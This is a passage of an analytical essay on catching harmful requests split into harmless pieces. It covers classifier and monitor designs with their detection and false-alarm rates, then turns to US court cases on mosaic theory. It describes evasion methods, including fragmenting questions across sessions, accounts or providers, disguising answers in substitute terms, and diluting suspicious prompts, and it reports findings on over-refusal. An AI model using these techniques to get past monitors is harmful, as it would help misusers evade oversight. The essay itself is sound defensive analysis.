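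The theorem matters for a purchasing manager who asks whether to sign a five-year contract with the firm that the company is about to buy. The useful answer and the forbidden one are nearly the same, so no filter can let the manager learn much while letting the curious employee learn little. A chemistry student whose question overlaps with a hazardous one is in the same position as the manager. An employee who asks about parental leave is unaffected, because the answer has no connection with the acquisition.

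### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Developers have given their classifiers more context rather than adopt leakage limits of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers had found to get past Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers. They could scatter fragments of a question through a long harmless text and have the model put them together, or have the model answer in substitute terms. For example, an employee might ask the company assistant for a weather report in which each city stands for one of the four firms, and an output classifier would classify the answer as an ordinary weather report.

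These disguises also made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly in plain language but 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks. The gap between the two attacks worries Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that someone could invent a disguise that weakens the model even less.

Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks each new part of the answer together with the prompt. It would read the weather report alongside the instruction that explains the cities. Because it also used 50% more compute, Cunningham and colleagues added a lighter classifier in front, which reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the exchange classifier. This first classifier can raise many false alarms, because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

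The final version uses a probe for the first stage. A probe is a simple formula that estimates harm from numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer, so it needs almost no extra computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the stronger classifier, and a weighted average of their two scores determines the final decision.

| System | Computing cost (original pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack prompts | Ordinary traffic refused |
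|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

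The evidence for better protection is weaker, because the vulnerability rates are based on few cases. Paid testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 prompts against the original pair and one in 198,000 against the final version. If the two systems were equally strong, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The testers' effort and the model behind the filters also differed. Other evidence also suggests that the final version protects better. Four attacks on the original pair got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, while none did so against the final version in about 1,700 hours of testing.

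These tests also cover only security adversaries. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions. The graders scored the text the model produced, so the rates don't show how much a person could infer from a series of answers that the classifier correctly classified as harmless. In the acquisition example, the exchange classifier would process a question about translators together with the reply, but having both would not help it detect the leak.

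### How much a second check adds

OpenAI's safety report for its GPT-5.6 models describes a similar two-stage design, in which a fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block it. The report gives the system's recall on a deliberately difficult set of high-risk examples.

| Subject | Checking prompts | Checking answers | Overall |
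|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the prompt check and the answer check made mistakes independently, both would miss the same biology example 1.3% of the time (12.3% × 10.3%), and the overall recall would be 98.7%. In cybersecurity it would be 94.9%. The actual figures are lower, which suggests that many requests that look harmless also lead to answers that look harmless. In cybersecurity, checking both prompts and answers raised recall by less than one percentage point over checking answers alone.

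OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same design for a more capable model and includes an outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. SecureBio counted outright blocks and replies that avoided the substance of the question as refusals.

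OpenAI also tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent is typically clear only from the whole conversation. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company has widened the context its monitors use for high-risk users, so they check more than a single exchange.

### Requests that the model has to piece together

Giving a system the whole context helps only if it draws the right conclusion from it. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 language models in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They presented each of 100 harmful requests from a standard test set either in full or in pieces, none of which stated the whole request. They gave the models the pieces alone or inserted at random places in a long book, followed by a neutral instruction to use the inserted facts.

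The table shows how often, on average, a model's reply did not fully carry out the harmful request.

| Form of the request | No other text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two pieces that fit together directly | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three pieces, each depending on the one before | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four pieces with a missing link to infer | 52% | 40% | 40% |

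Splitting the request caused most of the drop, and the surrounding text added somewhat to it. When the request was split into four pieces placed among 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 avoided full compliance in 78% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 42% and Gemini 3 Pro in 11%. All 15 models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra.

A model might comply without realising what it had put together, or it might recognise that the request was harmful and comply anyway. To check that models could put the pieces together at all, Fu and colleagues first split harmless requests in the same way, and the small open model GPT-oss-20b reconstructed at least 95% of them. They then read its reasoning on harmful requests whose pieces were spread among 16,000 tokens. At the lowest reasoning effort, it failed to recognise the request as harmful in 72.7% of cases, and in another 20.3% it gave a warning and complied. At the highest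 effort, these figures fell to 13.0% and 10.0%.

More reasoning therefore helps. For the larger GPT-oss-120b, the average share of safe replies rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high, but the last step more than doubled the length of the reasoning. Extra safety training reduced usefulness more. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of safe replies to split requests from 34.2% to 82.3%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.6% to 41.2%.

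The percentages may make the models look safer than they are, because Fu and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe only if it fully achieved the harmful aim. They counted partial answers as safe, along with replies from models that lost track of the pieces. However, some of the pieces contained hints of the harmful aim, which a filter might have caught.

An output filter also has a better chance here than in the acquisition example, where the reader combines the pieces and the conclusion never appears in any text the company could check. When a model pieces together a harmful request and carries it out, its answer states the forbidden content openly, and a classifier can recognise that content without having to combine the pieces itself.

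### Comparing with a reader who lacks the model

Much of the information in a model's harmless answers is available elsewhere, so a company could argue that its model adds nothing. The employee could learn about the office search from property advertisements and about the translators from a job website. O'Brien and colleagues made a similar point about models that receive missing facts in the prompt.

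The leakage measure can test this argument if it uses the right baseline. Glukhov and colleagues compared each attacking model's belief after the conversation with its belief from its own knowledge alone, and they call the difference marginal risk. But a real attacker without the larger model would still have a search engine and a library. A fair comparison gives that attacker the same sources and the same amount of time as an attacker who has the model.

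Suppose a researcher sets a harmless puzzle of similar difficulty and randomly assigns volunteers to four groups. Each group has two hours and access to the public web. The invented results below show the average belief in the right answer, which we treat for simplicity as the belief of one typical reader.

| What the group can use | Belief in the right answer | Leakage beyond public sources |
|---|---|---|
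| Public sources only | 0.60 | 0 |
| Public sources and a freely downloadable model | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Public sources and the company's model with filters | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Public sources and the company's model without filters | 0.90 | 0.36 |

Most of the 1.15 that the unfiltered model appears to leak, measured from 0.25, came from public sources. The model still raises a reader's confidence from 0.60 to 0.90. Even when the facts are public, the conclusion may not be, because someone still has to find the relevant facts and connect them. The filters prevent a third of the rise in confidence, but no filter could bring confidence below 0.60.

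An attacker who can use the downloadable model is already at 0.75. Beyond that, the company's model leaks 0.05 with filters and 0.16 without them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* finds the strongest safeguards on a handful of capable models whose developers keep the weights private. It warns that these safeguards offer little practical security if anyone can download equally permissive and highly capable models.

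This way of counting can mislead when several developers use it. Suppose two companies are each about to release a model that would raise readers from 0.60 to 0.90. If each assumes that the other will release its model, each concludes that its own release adds nothing, although the two releases together add 0.36. The companies should also measure the joint effect against a world with neither model.

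The result depends on the reader. An expert may reach 0.90 from public sources alone, in which case the model adds nothing, while a beginner with the same sources may not get past 0.30. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model gives a non-expert serious help with a complex scientific task only if its information is reliable, detailed and specific, and covers the great majority of the steps. Non-experts usually can't check the answers, so a model that is often wrong may leave them worse off than a textbook would.

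Those conditions explain why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which would give a beginner dependable answers at every step. Splitting a question into harmless parts takes more skill, because the person, or another model, has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine the replies. In 2024, Glukhov and colleagues' small models could already do some of this work on exam questions. A test of marginal risk should therefore also include a group of beginners who use a capable model to plan their questions.

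## Checking whole conversations and accounts

The exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* judges each answer in the context of its conversation, but that context excludes the user's other conversations. An employee who wants to know which firm the company is buying can therefore pass the checks by asking about travel, translators, software and offices in four separate conversations. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured how often filters detect harm in such pieces. They had a language model split 253 harmful computer tasks into about six steps each, then had three safety classifiers judge each step on its own. The classifiers labelled about 97% of the steps harmless. At that rate, all six steps of a task would pass about 83% of the time if the decisions were independent.

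A provider can respond by judging a whole conversation, a whole account or many accounts together. The Army relied on the same idea in *Taylor v. Department of the Army*, when it argued that its staff would notice anyone who requested its units' ratings one by one. A provider with millions of users needs software to do this. The table shows four designs that researchers have tested.

| Unit | What the provider stores | What the monitor compares | What triggers action |
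|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | The messages so far | The newest message with everything before it | A suspicion score above a threshold |
| One account | The user's most suspicious prompts from all conversations | Those prompts with one another | A verdict that the user is harmful, after which the provider refuses further requests |
| Many accounts, grouped by similarity | Suspicious transcripts, sorted into groups of similar requests | A new request with the most suspicious transcripts in its group | A fairly high score for the request, or a build-up of moderate scores in the group, which sends the request to a second model |
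| Many sessions, searched by aim | Past questions from all sessions | A new question with the past questions most likely to serve the same aim | A verdict that the questions together serve a harmful aim |

### Following a conversation as it grows

In 2025, Yueh-Han and others proposed lightweight monitors that reread a conversation after each new message and estimate whether the requests so far serve a harmful goal. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested nine of the prompts from that work alongside other monitor designs. They used the 582 harmful and 583 benign split tasks that Yueh-Han and others had published, with a language model playing the assistant.

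Pramod and colleagues allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of the benign conversations. They measured how many harmful conversations each monitor flagged, and how often its first flag came at a useful time, between the assistant's first harmful step and the step that completed the goal. The table shows the results when the monitor was Gemma 4, a small open model from Google.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag at a useful time |
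|---|---|---|
| The assistant's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| All requests and tool results so far (Yueh-Han and others' basic prompt) | 94.4% | 13.6% |
| The whole conversation so far | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The assistant's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious quotations picked out of the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

A monitor that read the whole conversation caught 17 percentage points more than one that read a single message. The single-message monitor still did well, probably because the assistant in these tests eventually does something openly harmful, such as mailing stolen data to the attacker. In the acquisition example, by contrast, every message is ordinary.

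Most of the badly timed flags came too early. The monitor that judged the whole conversation raised its first flag before any harmful step in 57% of the harmful conversations. An early warning can be useful, but it leaves a reviewer little evidence to act on. With most models, the monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the assistant had refused at the first harmful step. Mixing harmless requests into the harmful tasks made less difference, lowering recall by one to five points.

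With Gemma 4, four of Yueh-Han and others' nine prompts could not meet a 10% limit on false alarms, and even 10% is very high for a service with many users. At a 2% limit, at most one of Pramod and colleagues' three main designs had a workable threshold on the split tasks.

Results also depend heavily on the attack. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a monitor that reread the conversation after every turn caught only 12.1% of 2,526 successful attacks, while flagging 15.1% of clean conversations. Each turn in those attacks was polite, and the harm came from the turns combined.

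### Keeping an account's most suspicious prompts

A user can escape a conversation monitor by opening a new conversation. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, therefore tested monitors that track activity across an account's conversations. They needed questions on which an attacker would benefit from a stronger model, so they selected 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak downloadable models usually got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and strong models could answer when they did not refuse.

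In this attack, a weak model splits a question into harmless-looking parts, sends them to a strong model and combines the replies. GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the questions when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, splitting did about as well as the best jailbreak, with 46.0% compared to 46.7%. Splitting lowered the score on questions that the strong model would answer directly, so the attack works by avoiding refusals rather than by improving the model's reasoning.

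The parts were hard to detect one at a time. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 on the parts and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of both attacks raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

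The simplest account-level monitor reads the user's most recent prompts. In this study it could read only about 30, so an attacker could push the harmful ones out of view by asking enough harmless questions in between. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues instead kept the 30 prompts with the highest suspicion scores from the user's whole history. A classifier then read those prompts together and decided whether the user was harmful. With Llama 3 70B as the classifier, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. The specially trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, which suggests that spotting a pattern across prompts takes a more capable model.

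The stored prompts also made dilution less effective. The table shows the share of alerts that were correct when each detector was set to 90% recall.

| Share of a harmful user's prompts that are harmful | Single-prompt detector | Stored suspicious prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |

The comparison favours the stored prompts somewhat, because one detector counts prompts and the other counts users. Adding harmless questions makes harmful prompts rarer but leaves the number of harmful users unchanged. Even with stored prompts, more than 80% of the alerts were wrong at every level of dilution.

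### Linking many accounts

AI companies have reported finding misuse by connecting requests that looked ordinary on their own. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues cite a February 2025 report from OpenAI about people who made fraudulent job applications and used its models for tasks ranging from writing cover letters to answering interview questions. They also cite Anthropic's November 2025 report on a cyber-espionage campaign, which Anthropic disrupted partly by identifying and banning the accounts involved. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attackers targeted about thirty victims and split the work into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic later identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

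These cases show that investigators can find such campaigns, but they give no detection rate, because nobody knows how many campaigns went unnoticed. Finding one afterwards also doesn't undo the harm. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues therefore built a monitor that links accounts while requests are arriving:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. Software converts the request and its context into a list of numbers, and places it in the group whose average is closest. If no group is close enough, it starts a new one.
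3. Each group keeps its most suspicious transcripts and discards duplicates.
4. If the request itself scores fairly high, or if several transcripts in its group have moderately high scores, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the request.

Comparing a request with group averages takes much less computation than comparing it with every past transcript. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay because few reached the last step.

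In the test, a weaker model supervised copies of GPT-5.2 that each received only a fragment of a cybersecurity exercise. The supervisor solved none of the exercises alone but 37% to 40% of them with the copies' help. An ordinary monitor caught these attacks about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues then hid the attacks among harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false alarm if the monitor refused anything in it.

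With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the linked monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of attacks, with false alarms in 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75.0%, with false alarms in 2.72%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the linked monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%, both with false alarms in 1.47% of harmless conversations. Linking accounts helps, but the linked monitor caught a smaller share of attacks as harmless traffic grew, and a large provider would have far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one.

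Six testers also spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that changing the vocabulary could scatter one attack across several groups, so the final version checks a set of related groups. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers kept reusing variants of the same prompt under new user names.

### Combined risk and the quality of single answers

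Grouping requests by similarity works less well when the parts of a task have little in common. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies that case and begins by explaining why the attack might become more effective as models improve.

Suppose an attacker asks *k* permitted questions in separate sessions and combines the answers. Let *R* be the probability that the combination is forbidden. Let *R\** be the same probability if the answers came from a perfect learner, one that exactly reproduces the distribution of answers in its training data. Liao and colleagues prove that

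|*R* − *R\**| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2),

where Δ is the model's excess loss, meaning how much worse it predicts those answers than the perfect learner does. Δ equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers depart from the perfect learner's. For *k* independent answers, the divergences add up to *k*Δ, and combining the answers cannot increase that total. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ.

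For example, suppose *R\** is 0.60 and the attacker asks five questions. If Δ is 0.01, the difference is at most 0.16, so the model's risk lies between 0.44 and 0.76. If a better model reduces Δ to 0.001, the range narrows to between 0.55 and 0.65. A better model therefore stays closer to the risk that the training data imply. Improving a model can raise or lower its risk, and one that starts at 0.76 would become safer.

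The bound is also loose. Δ covers a whole answer, so an excess of 0.01 per token adds up to 1 over 100 tokens. With five such answers the limit is 1.58, which is uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Safety training also moves a model away from the answers in its training data, so a model can have a large Δ because it refuses.

#### Instructions withheld from training

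Liao and colleagues next tested whether small models could recover an instruction that their training text never stated. They took 100 entries from the how-to site WikiHow and had a language model break each into separate facts. They mixed the facts into ordinary web text but withheld the instructions, much as *Connecting the Dots* withheld the names of cities. They then trained models that differed only in width (the number of values used to represent each token), which ranged from 32 to 512. Wider models gave the withheld instructions a higher probability.

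Wider models predict most text better, so the experiment needed a control. The paper's main text describes the control as 100 other instructions whose facts the researchers also added to the training text. The appendix describes it as models that received the facts behind other instructions but were scored on the same withheld instructions. Only the appendix's version would isolate the effect of the facts. The advantage over the control grew with model width, which fits the idea that larger models combine scattered facts better. But the researchers measured only the probability each model assigned to a finished instruction and did not have the models write one.

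#### The test on 600 aims

Liao and colleagues also tested existing models on 600 harmful aims, 50 in each of 12 fields. A 14-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed split each aim into five neutral questions, another model answered them, and the first model combined the answers. Only the answering model varied between tests. Four other language models compared the combined results two at a time, and a comparison counted if at least three chose the same winner. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger answering models generally gave the attacker more useful results.

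The judges also scored each result from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it was. The average was 0.85 with the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), 0.96 with the 32-billion-parameter version, and 0.98, the highest, with GPT-5.2. A score of 0.85 with such a small model suggests that the judges were generous, or that the model combining the answers added its own knowledge despite instructions not to. No human expert checked the results. Liao and colleagues also didn't compare them with what an attacker could get by asking directly, so the test doesn't measure marginal risk.

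Its most useful finding is that refusals seem to protect more when they leave nothing to combine. Of the 24,000 answers to the neutral questions, 3.2% were outright refusals and 7.2% were partial ones, which still gave relevant mechanisms, categories or examples. GPT-5.2 refused outright only 1.8% of the time and partially 19.2% of the time, the highest partial rate of the eight models, yet its answers scored highest after combination. DeepSeek-Chat refused outright most often, 11.1% of the time, and did comparatively poorly in the paired comparisons. Models in Wen and Li's study failed in a similar way to GPT-5.2 when they withheld an interviewee's name but gave the person's job title and institutions.

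### Gathering related questions from separate sessions

Someone building a robot might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. Ordinary search software matches questions by meaning, so it may not connect these. Liao and colleagues trained IntentAlign-MiniLM, a small model with 22 million parameters, to give similar lists of numbers to questions asked for the same purpose. When a new question arrives, the model retrieves the closest past questions from all sessions, and a separate language model judges the whole set.

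They tested it on 2,005 questions from 334 aims that it had not seen in training, half of them harmful, and reworded every new question. On average, the top ten results included 64.9% of the other questions from the same aim. The best of three much larger search models found 58.8%, and the same small model without the special training found 53.0%.

The table shows how well four language models then classified the questions as harmful or benign, given the five closest matches for each.

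| Classifier | Recall | Precision | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 72.0% | 85.9% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.1% | 91.3% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.5% | 95.3% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 91.2% | 9.0% |

More context helped every classifier. Llama's recall rose from 49.5% with one retrieved question to 76.5% with five. A larger classifier was not always better, because Qwen3 14B classified many harmful sets as benign.

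These figures come from favourable conditions. When each test question arrived, the store already held every other question serving the same aim, as if the attacker were always asking the last one. In a real attack, the first question would have no related questions to retrieve. The store also contained only questions from split tasks, and 55% of the test questions served harmful aims.

In a separate test, Liao and colleagues replaced the questions from other split tasks with 50,000 real user messages. The closest match to a new question came from the right aim 95.7% of the time. Putting back the questions from 24 other aims reduced this to 91.0%. When they instead added five similar questions with different aims for each new question, it fell to 77.2%, so similar questions were a bigger problem than the volume of unrelated ones. Accuracy fell most for harmful aims. In the hardest version,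 with both additions, the five search models found a correct closest match for 51% to 62% of harmful questions, compared with 88% to 96% of benign ones. The test measured only retrieval, so the complete system's false-alarm rate among ordinary users remains unknown.

### When almost every account is innocent

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its monitor has 90% recall and flags 1% of innocent accounts.

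| | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 900 | 999,990 |
| Still flagged after a second review | 810 | 810 |

The monitor raises about a million false alerts along with its 900 true ones, so roughly one alert in 1,100 is correct. Banning every flagged account would shut out about a million innocent people to stop 900 malicious ones.

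The last row shows how accurate a second review must be for half of the remaining alerts to be right. If it recognises 90% of the malicious accounts it sees, 810 remain flagged, so at most 810 innocent accounts can remain flagged too. The review must therefore clear 99.92% of the innocent accounts that reach it, or 99.991% for nine in ten alerts to be right. In both cases, the two stages together find 81% of the malicious accounts.

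At ten minutes per alert, human review would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 100 people. A language model could do most of the reading, but the innocent accounts that reach it already look suspicious. They might belong to toxicology students, security engineers or crime novelists. A second model that reads the same transcripts is likely to repeat many of the first one's mistakes, as OpenAI's prompt and answer checks often missed the same examples. The second stage would do better with a different kind of evidence, such as a verified employer or a payment card already linked to a banned account.

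The example also makes the optimistic assumption that the monitor is 90 times as likely to flag a malicious account as an innocent one. Liao and colleagues' system with Llama 3.1 8B was only 8.5 times as likely to flag a harmful question as a benign one. If one question in 100,000 served a harmful aim, about one in 11,700 of its alerts would be correct, compared with 91% in the test. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' false-alarm rate of 1.47% applies to each conversation, so if the errors were independent, a user with 50 harmless conversations would have a 52% chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

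Alerts are much easier to handle inside an organisation. If 5 of a company's 5,000 employees are trying to extract a secret from its assistant, the same monitor produces four or five true alerts and about 50 false ones. A security team can examine all of them. The company also knows who its employees are, while a public service may have only an email address for each user.

### What an account history leaves out

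An attacker can split an attack across several accounts, so each account's record contains only part of it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that creating accounts takes effort and payment details, and that switching between them can look unusual. Stricter identity checks would make this harder. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues link accounts, which reduces the problem but relies on the fragments of the attack resembling one another.

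No provider can search another provider's records. If an attacker splits five questions among five providers, each provider sees one harmless question. Kothamasu and colleagues raise this objection to account-level defences. Providers could share their records, but then many more people could search a user's private questions.

An attacker can split the task and combine the answers using a downloadable model, which leaves no record with any provider. The finished result then never passes through a company's output filter. Downloadable models can also make the company's model unnecessary. In Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues' tests, the downloadable Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the biology questions both alone and with GPT-5's help. The older Qwen2.5-72B improved from 68% to 78% with GPT-5's help. Monitoring GPT-5 more closely would therefore not have hindered an attacker using Qwen3-235B.

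A complete history is not always enough either, because the monitor still has to work out what the pieces reveal together. A monitor that checks the employee's four questions won't detect the leak unless it is given the fact that the company is planning an acquisition and the clues that point to the target. But then the monitor also holds the secret, and its refusals could reveal it.

Keeping histories also creates a privacy risk. Ko and colleagues could identify people from their AOL search histories, and users may tell a chatbot more than they type into a search engine. A store of everyone's questions would be valuable to a thief, and a court could order the provider to hand it over. Keeping only each user's 30 most suspicious prompts reduces the volume, but those prompts may include the questions about drugs, self-harm or crime that the user least wants anyone to read. Deleting records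 after a month limits the damage from a breach but lets an attacker avoid detection by waiting a month between questions. Partly because of these problems, Liao and colleagues present their method as a tool for monitoring and triage rather than a complete defence.

Linking accounts can also lead a provider to refuse one user's question because of what others have asked, much as one person's questions to a database can force its auditor to refuse someone else's. The provider might group a pharmacist's routine question with several suspicious ones from strangers and refuse to answer it. It could not fully explain the refusal without revealing what the strangers had asked.

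## Deciding how much to withhold

A provider that refuses a pharmacist's question because of what other users have asked can argue that the answer might have been the last fact someone needed to work out something harmful. The same argument applies to almost any answer, since nobody can rule out that some reader lacks only that fact. US government agencies have made this argument in court since the 1970s, often in Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lawsuits, and judges have had to decide how much secrecy it justifies.

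FOIA lets anyone request an agency's records. The agency must release them unless it can show that one of nine exemptions applies, such as those for classified information, personal privacy and law enforcement. Even then, it may delete only the exempt parts and must release any "reasonably segregable portion" that remains. This requirement, which lawyers call segregability, in effect makes agencies redact by span, and it works well as long as officials can judge each portion separately. Agencies turn to mosaic theory when they want to withhold portions that look harmless.

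### The CIA's legal bills

In 1976, Morton Halperin asked the CIA for its fee agreements with private lawyers and for their bills. The agency released the papers on unclassified work but withheld the names and fees of lawyers who had worked on covert activities. It argued that a hostile intelligence service could follow a named lawyer to other contacts, and that an analyst could estimate the size and nature of an operation from the legal bill.

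In *Halperin v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1980), Judge Wilkey, writing for the D.C. Circuit, upheld the CIA's refusals to release the names and the fees. He admitted that the CIA had a weaker case for withholding the fees, but justified withholding them by comparing intelligence to a jigsaw puzzle, in which a piece that looks unimportant may help to place others. Under the standard he applied, judges accept an agency's prediction of harm if it is plausible and reasonably detailed, unless other evidence contradicts it or the agency has acted in bad faith.

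Halperin objected that the CIA was only speculating. Wilkey replied that every prediction of harm is partly speculative, and that the agency could rarely point to past cases because a competent foreign service exploits a disclosure without drawing attention to itself. The reply is reasonable, but it removes the most obvious way to prove an agency wrong, because if nobody detects any harm, the agency can say that the adversary hid it.

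Later judges and officials often quoted the jigsaw comparison, but the CIA could have kept the fees secret without it. A separate law exempts the agency from disclosing salaries, and Wilkey held that this law also covered payments to these lawyers.

### From an institution to a researcher

The U.S. Supreme Court approved similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions that had worked on MKULTRA, a secret CIA programme of research into brainwashing and behaviour control. The Court held that the researchers were intelligence sources, whom the CIA's director had a legal duty to protect. It also let the director withhold the institutions' names, because someone familiar with the project could often identify the researcher from the institution.

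That claim is fairly specific because it identifies the fact at risk (a researcher's name), the piece that would reveal it (the institution) and the kind of reader who could connect the two. But the justices also gave agencies a much broader argument. They wrote that courts should give the director's decisions great deference because the director knows "the whole picture" and judges do not. They added that even an explanation of why something must stay secret could inform a foreign intelligence service.

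The CIA had already published many of the institutions' names, and the requesters argued that it could no longer withhold the others. The Court disagreed, partly because governments sometimes release information deliberately to send a message. A footnote in the opinion offers a simpler explanation for the release, which is that the director had contacted 80 institutions and published the names of those that had disclosed their own involvement or did not object. The CIA had therefore been able to go through the list one institution at a time.

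### The September 11 detainees

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government questioned more than a thousand people. It detained over 700 on immigration charges, 134 on federal criminal charges and an undisclosed number as witnesses. Several groups requested the names of the detainees and their lawyers, along with the dates and places of arrest, detention and release. They cited press reports that the government had mistreated detainees.

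A district judge ordered the Justice Department to release the names but let it withhold the dates and places. The judge held that mosaic theory applies only under the exemption for classified information, and that an agency relying on the law enforcement exemption has to assess each disclosure individually.

In *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003), the court voted two to one to reverse the order to release the detainees' names. Judge Sentelle reasoned that terrorist groups know roughly where their members were in September 2001, so a complete list of detainees would show them which members investigators had found and which regions the investigation was concentrating on. He deferred to the government's prediction of this harm as earlier courts had deferred to the CIA. The detainees were free to identify themselves, and the government had named several,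 but Sentelle thought that a few names revealed much less than a full list.

Judge Tatel, who dissented, accepted that the government could withhold some of the names. But a senior official had conceded in a sworn declaration that some detainees might have no useful information, and Tatel could not see what terrorists would learn from the names of people they had never heard of. The list also left out everyone the government had questioned but not detained. If it had detained two people in Detroit and questioned a thousand in Chicago, the list would have pointed terrorists to the wrong city.

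Tatel also objected that the majority treated every item alike. The government had given no reason for withholding release dates. It takes both the arrest date and the release date to work out how long the government held each person. The requesters, too, wanted to combine harmless pieces of information, to find out whether the government was holding people for long periods without charge. If an agency withholds such pieces to hide the pattern of an investigation, the public can't use them to check the agency's own conduct.

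Sentelle's argument is convincing for detainees with links to terrorist groups. It is weaker for the others, because Sentelle himself had to suggest that innocent detainees might have known the attackers or attended the same mosques. Tatel replied that if this was the government's concern, an official should have said so under oath, privately if necessary.

### Drug orders for Congress

Agencies have also used the mosaic argument to protect privacy. Irwin Arieff, a journalist at *Congressional Quarterly*, asked the Navy for records of the prescription drugs it had supplied to the medical office that treats members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and some other officials. The records gave the name, quantity and price of each drug and the date of each shipment, but did not mention patients.

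In 1982, a district court let the Navy withhold everything. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1982), the court applied the jigsaw reasoning from *Halperin* and held that a drug's name could be "the missing link" for someone who already knew a little about a member's health.

In *Arieff v. U.S. Department of the Navy* (1983), Judge Scalia reversed that decision on appeal. The Navy's doctor had said only that certain drugs suggest particular conditions, and nothing in the case indicated that quantities and prices would reveal anything private. The district court should therefore have considered which portions the Navy could release.

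Scalia also thought the inference was weak. About 600 people could have received the drugs, and the office might have ordered some of the drugs just to restock. The privacy exemption requires more than a "mere possibility" that someone will learn a patient's condition, and its wording is stricter than that of the rules that protect intelligence sources. The district court had also said that releasing the records would encourage speculation about members' health. Scalia answered that speculation isn't an invasion of privacy unless the records disclose something about an identifiable person.

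Scalia sent the case back to the district court rather than ordering the Navy to release the whole list. There, the Navy could try to show that particular entries would reveal someone's condition. To see why that was sensible, suppose a senator has visible symptoms, and a reader thinks it 30% likely that a certain disease is the cause. Only one drug treats the disease, every patient takes it, and the office orders it only when someone needs it.

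- If one person in 600 has the disease, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the other 599 patients needs the drug. Finding it on the list raises the reader's belief to only 40%.
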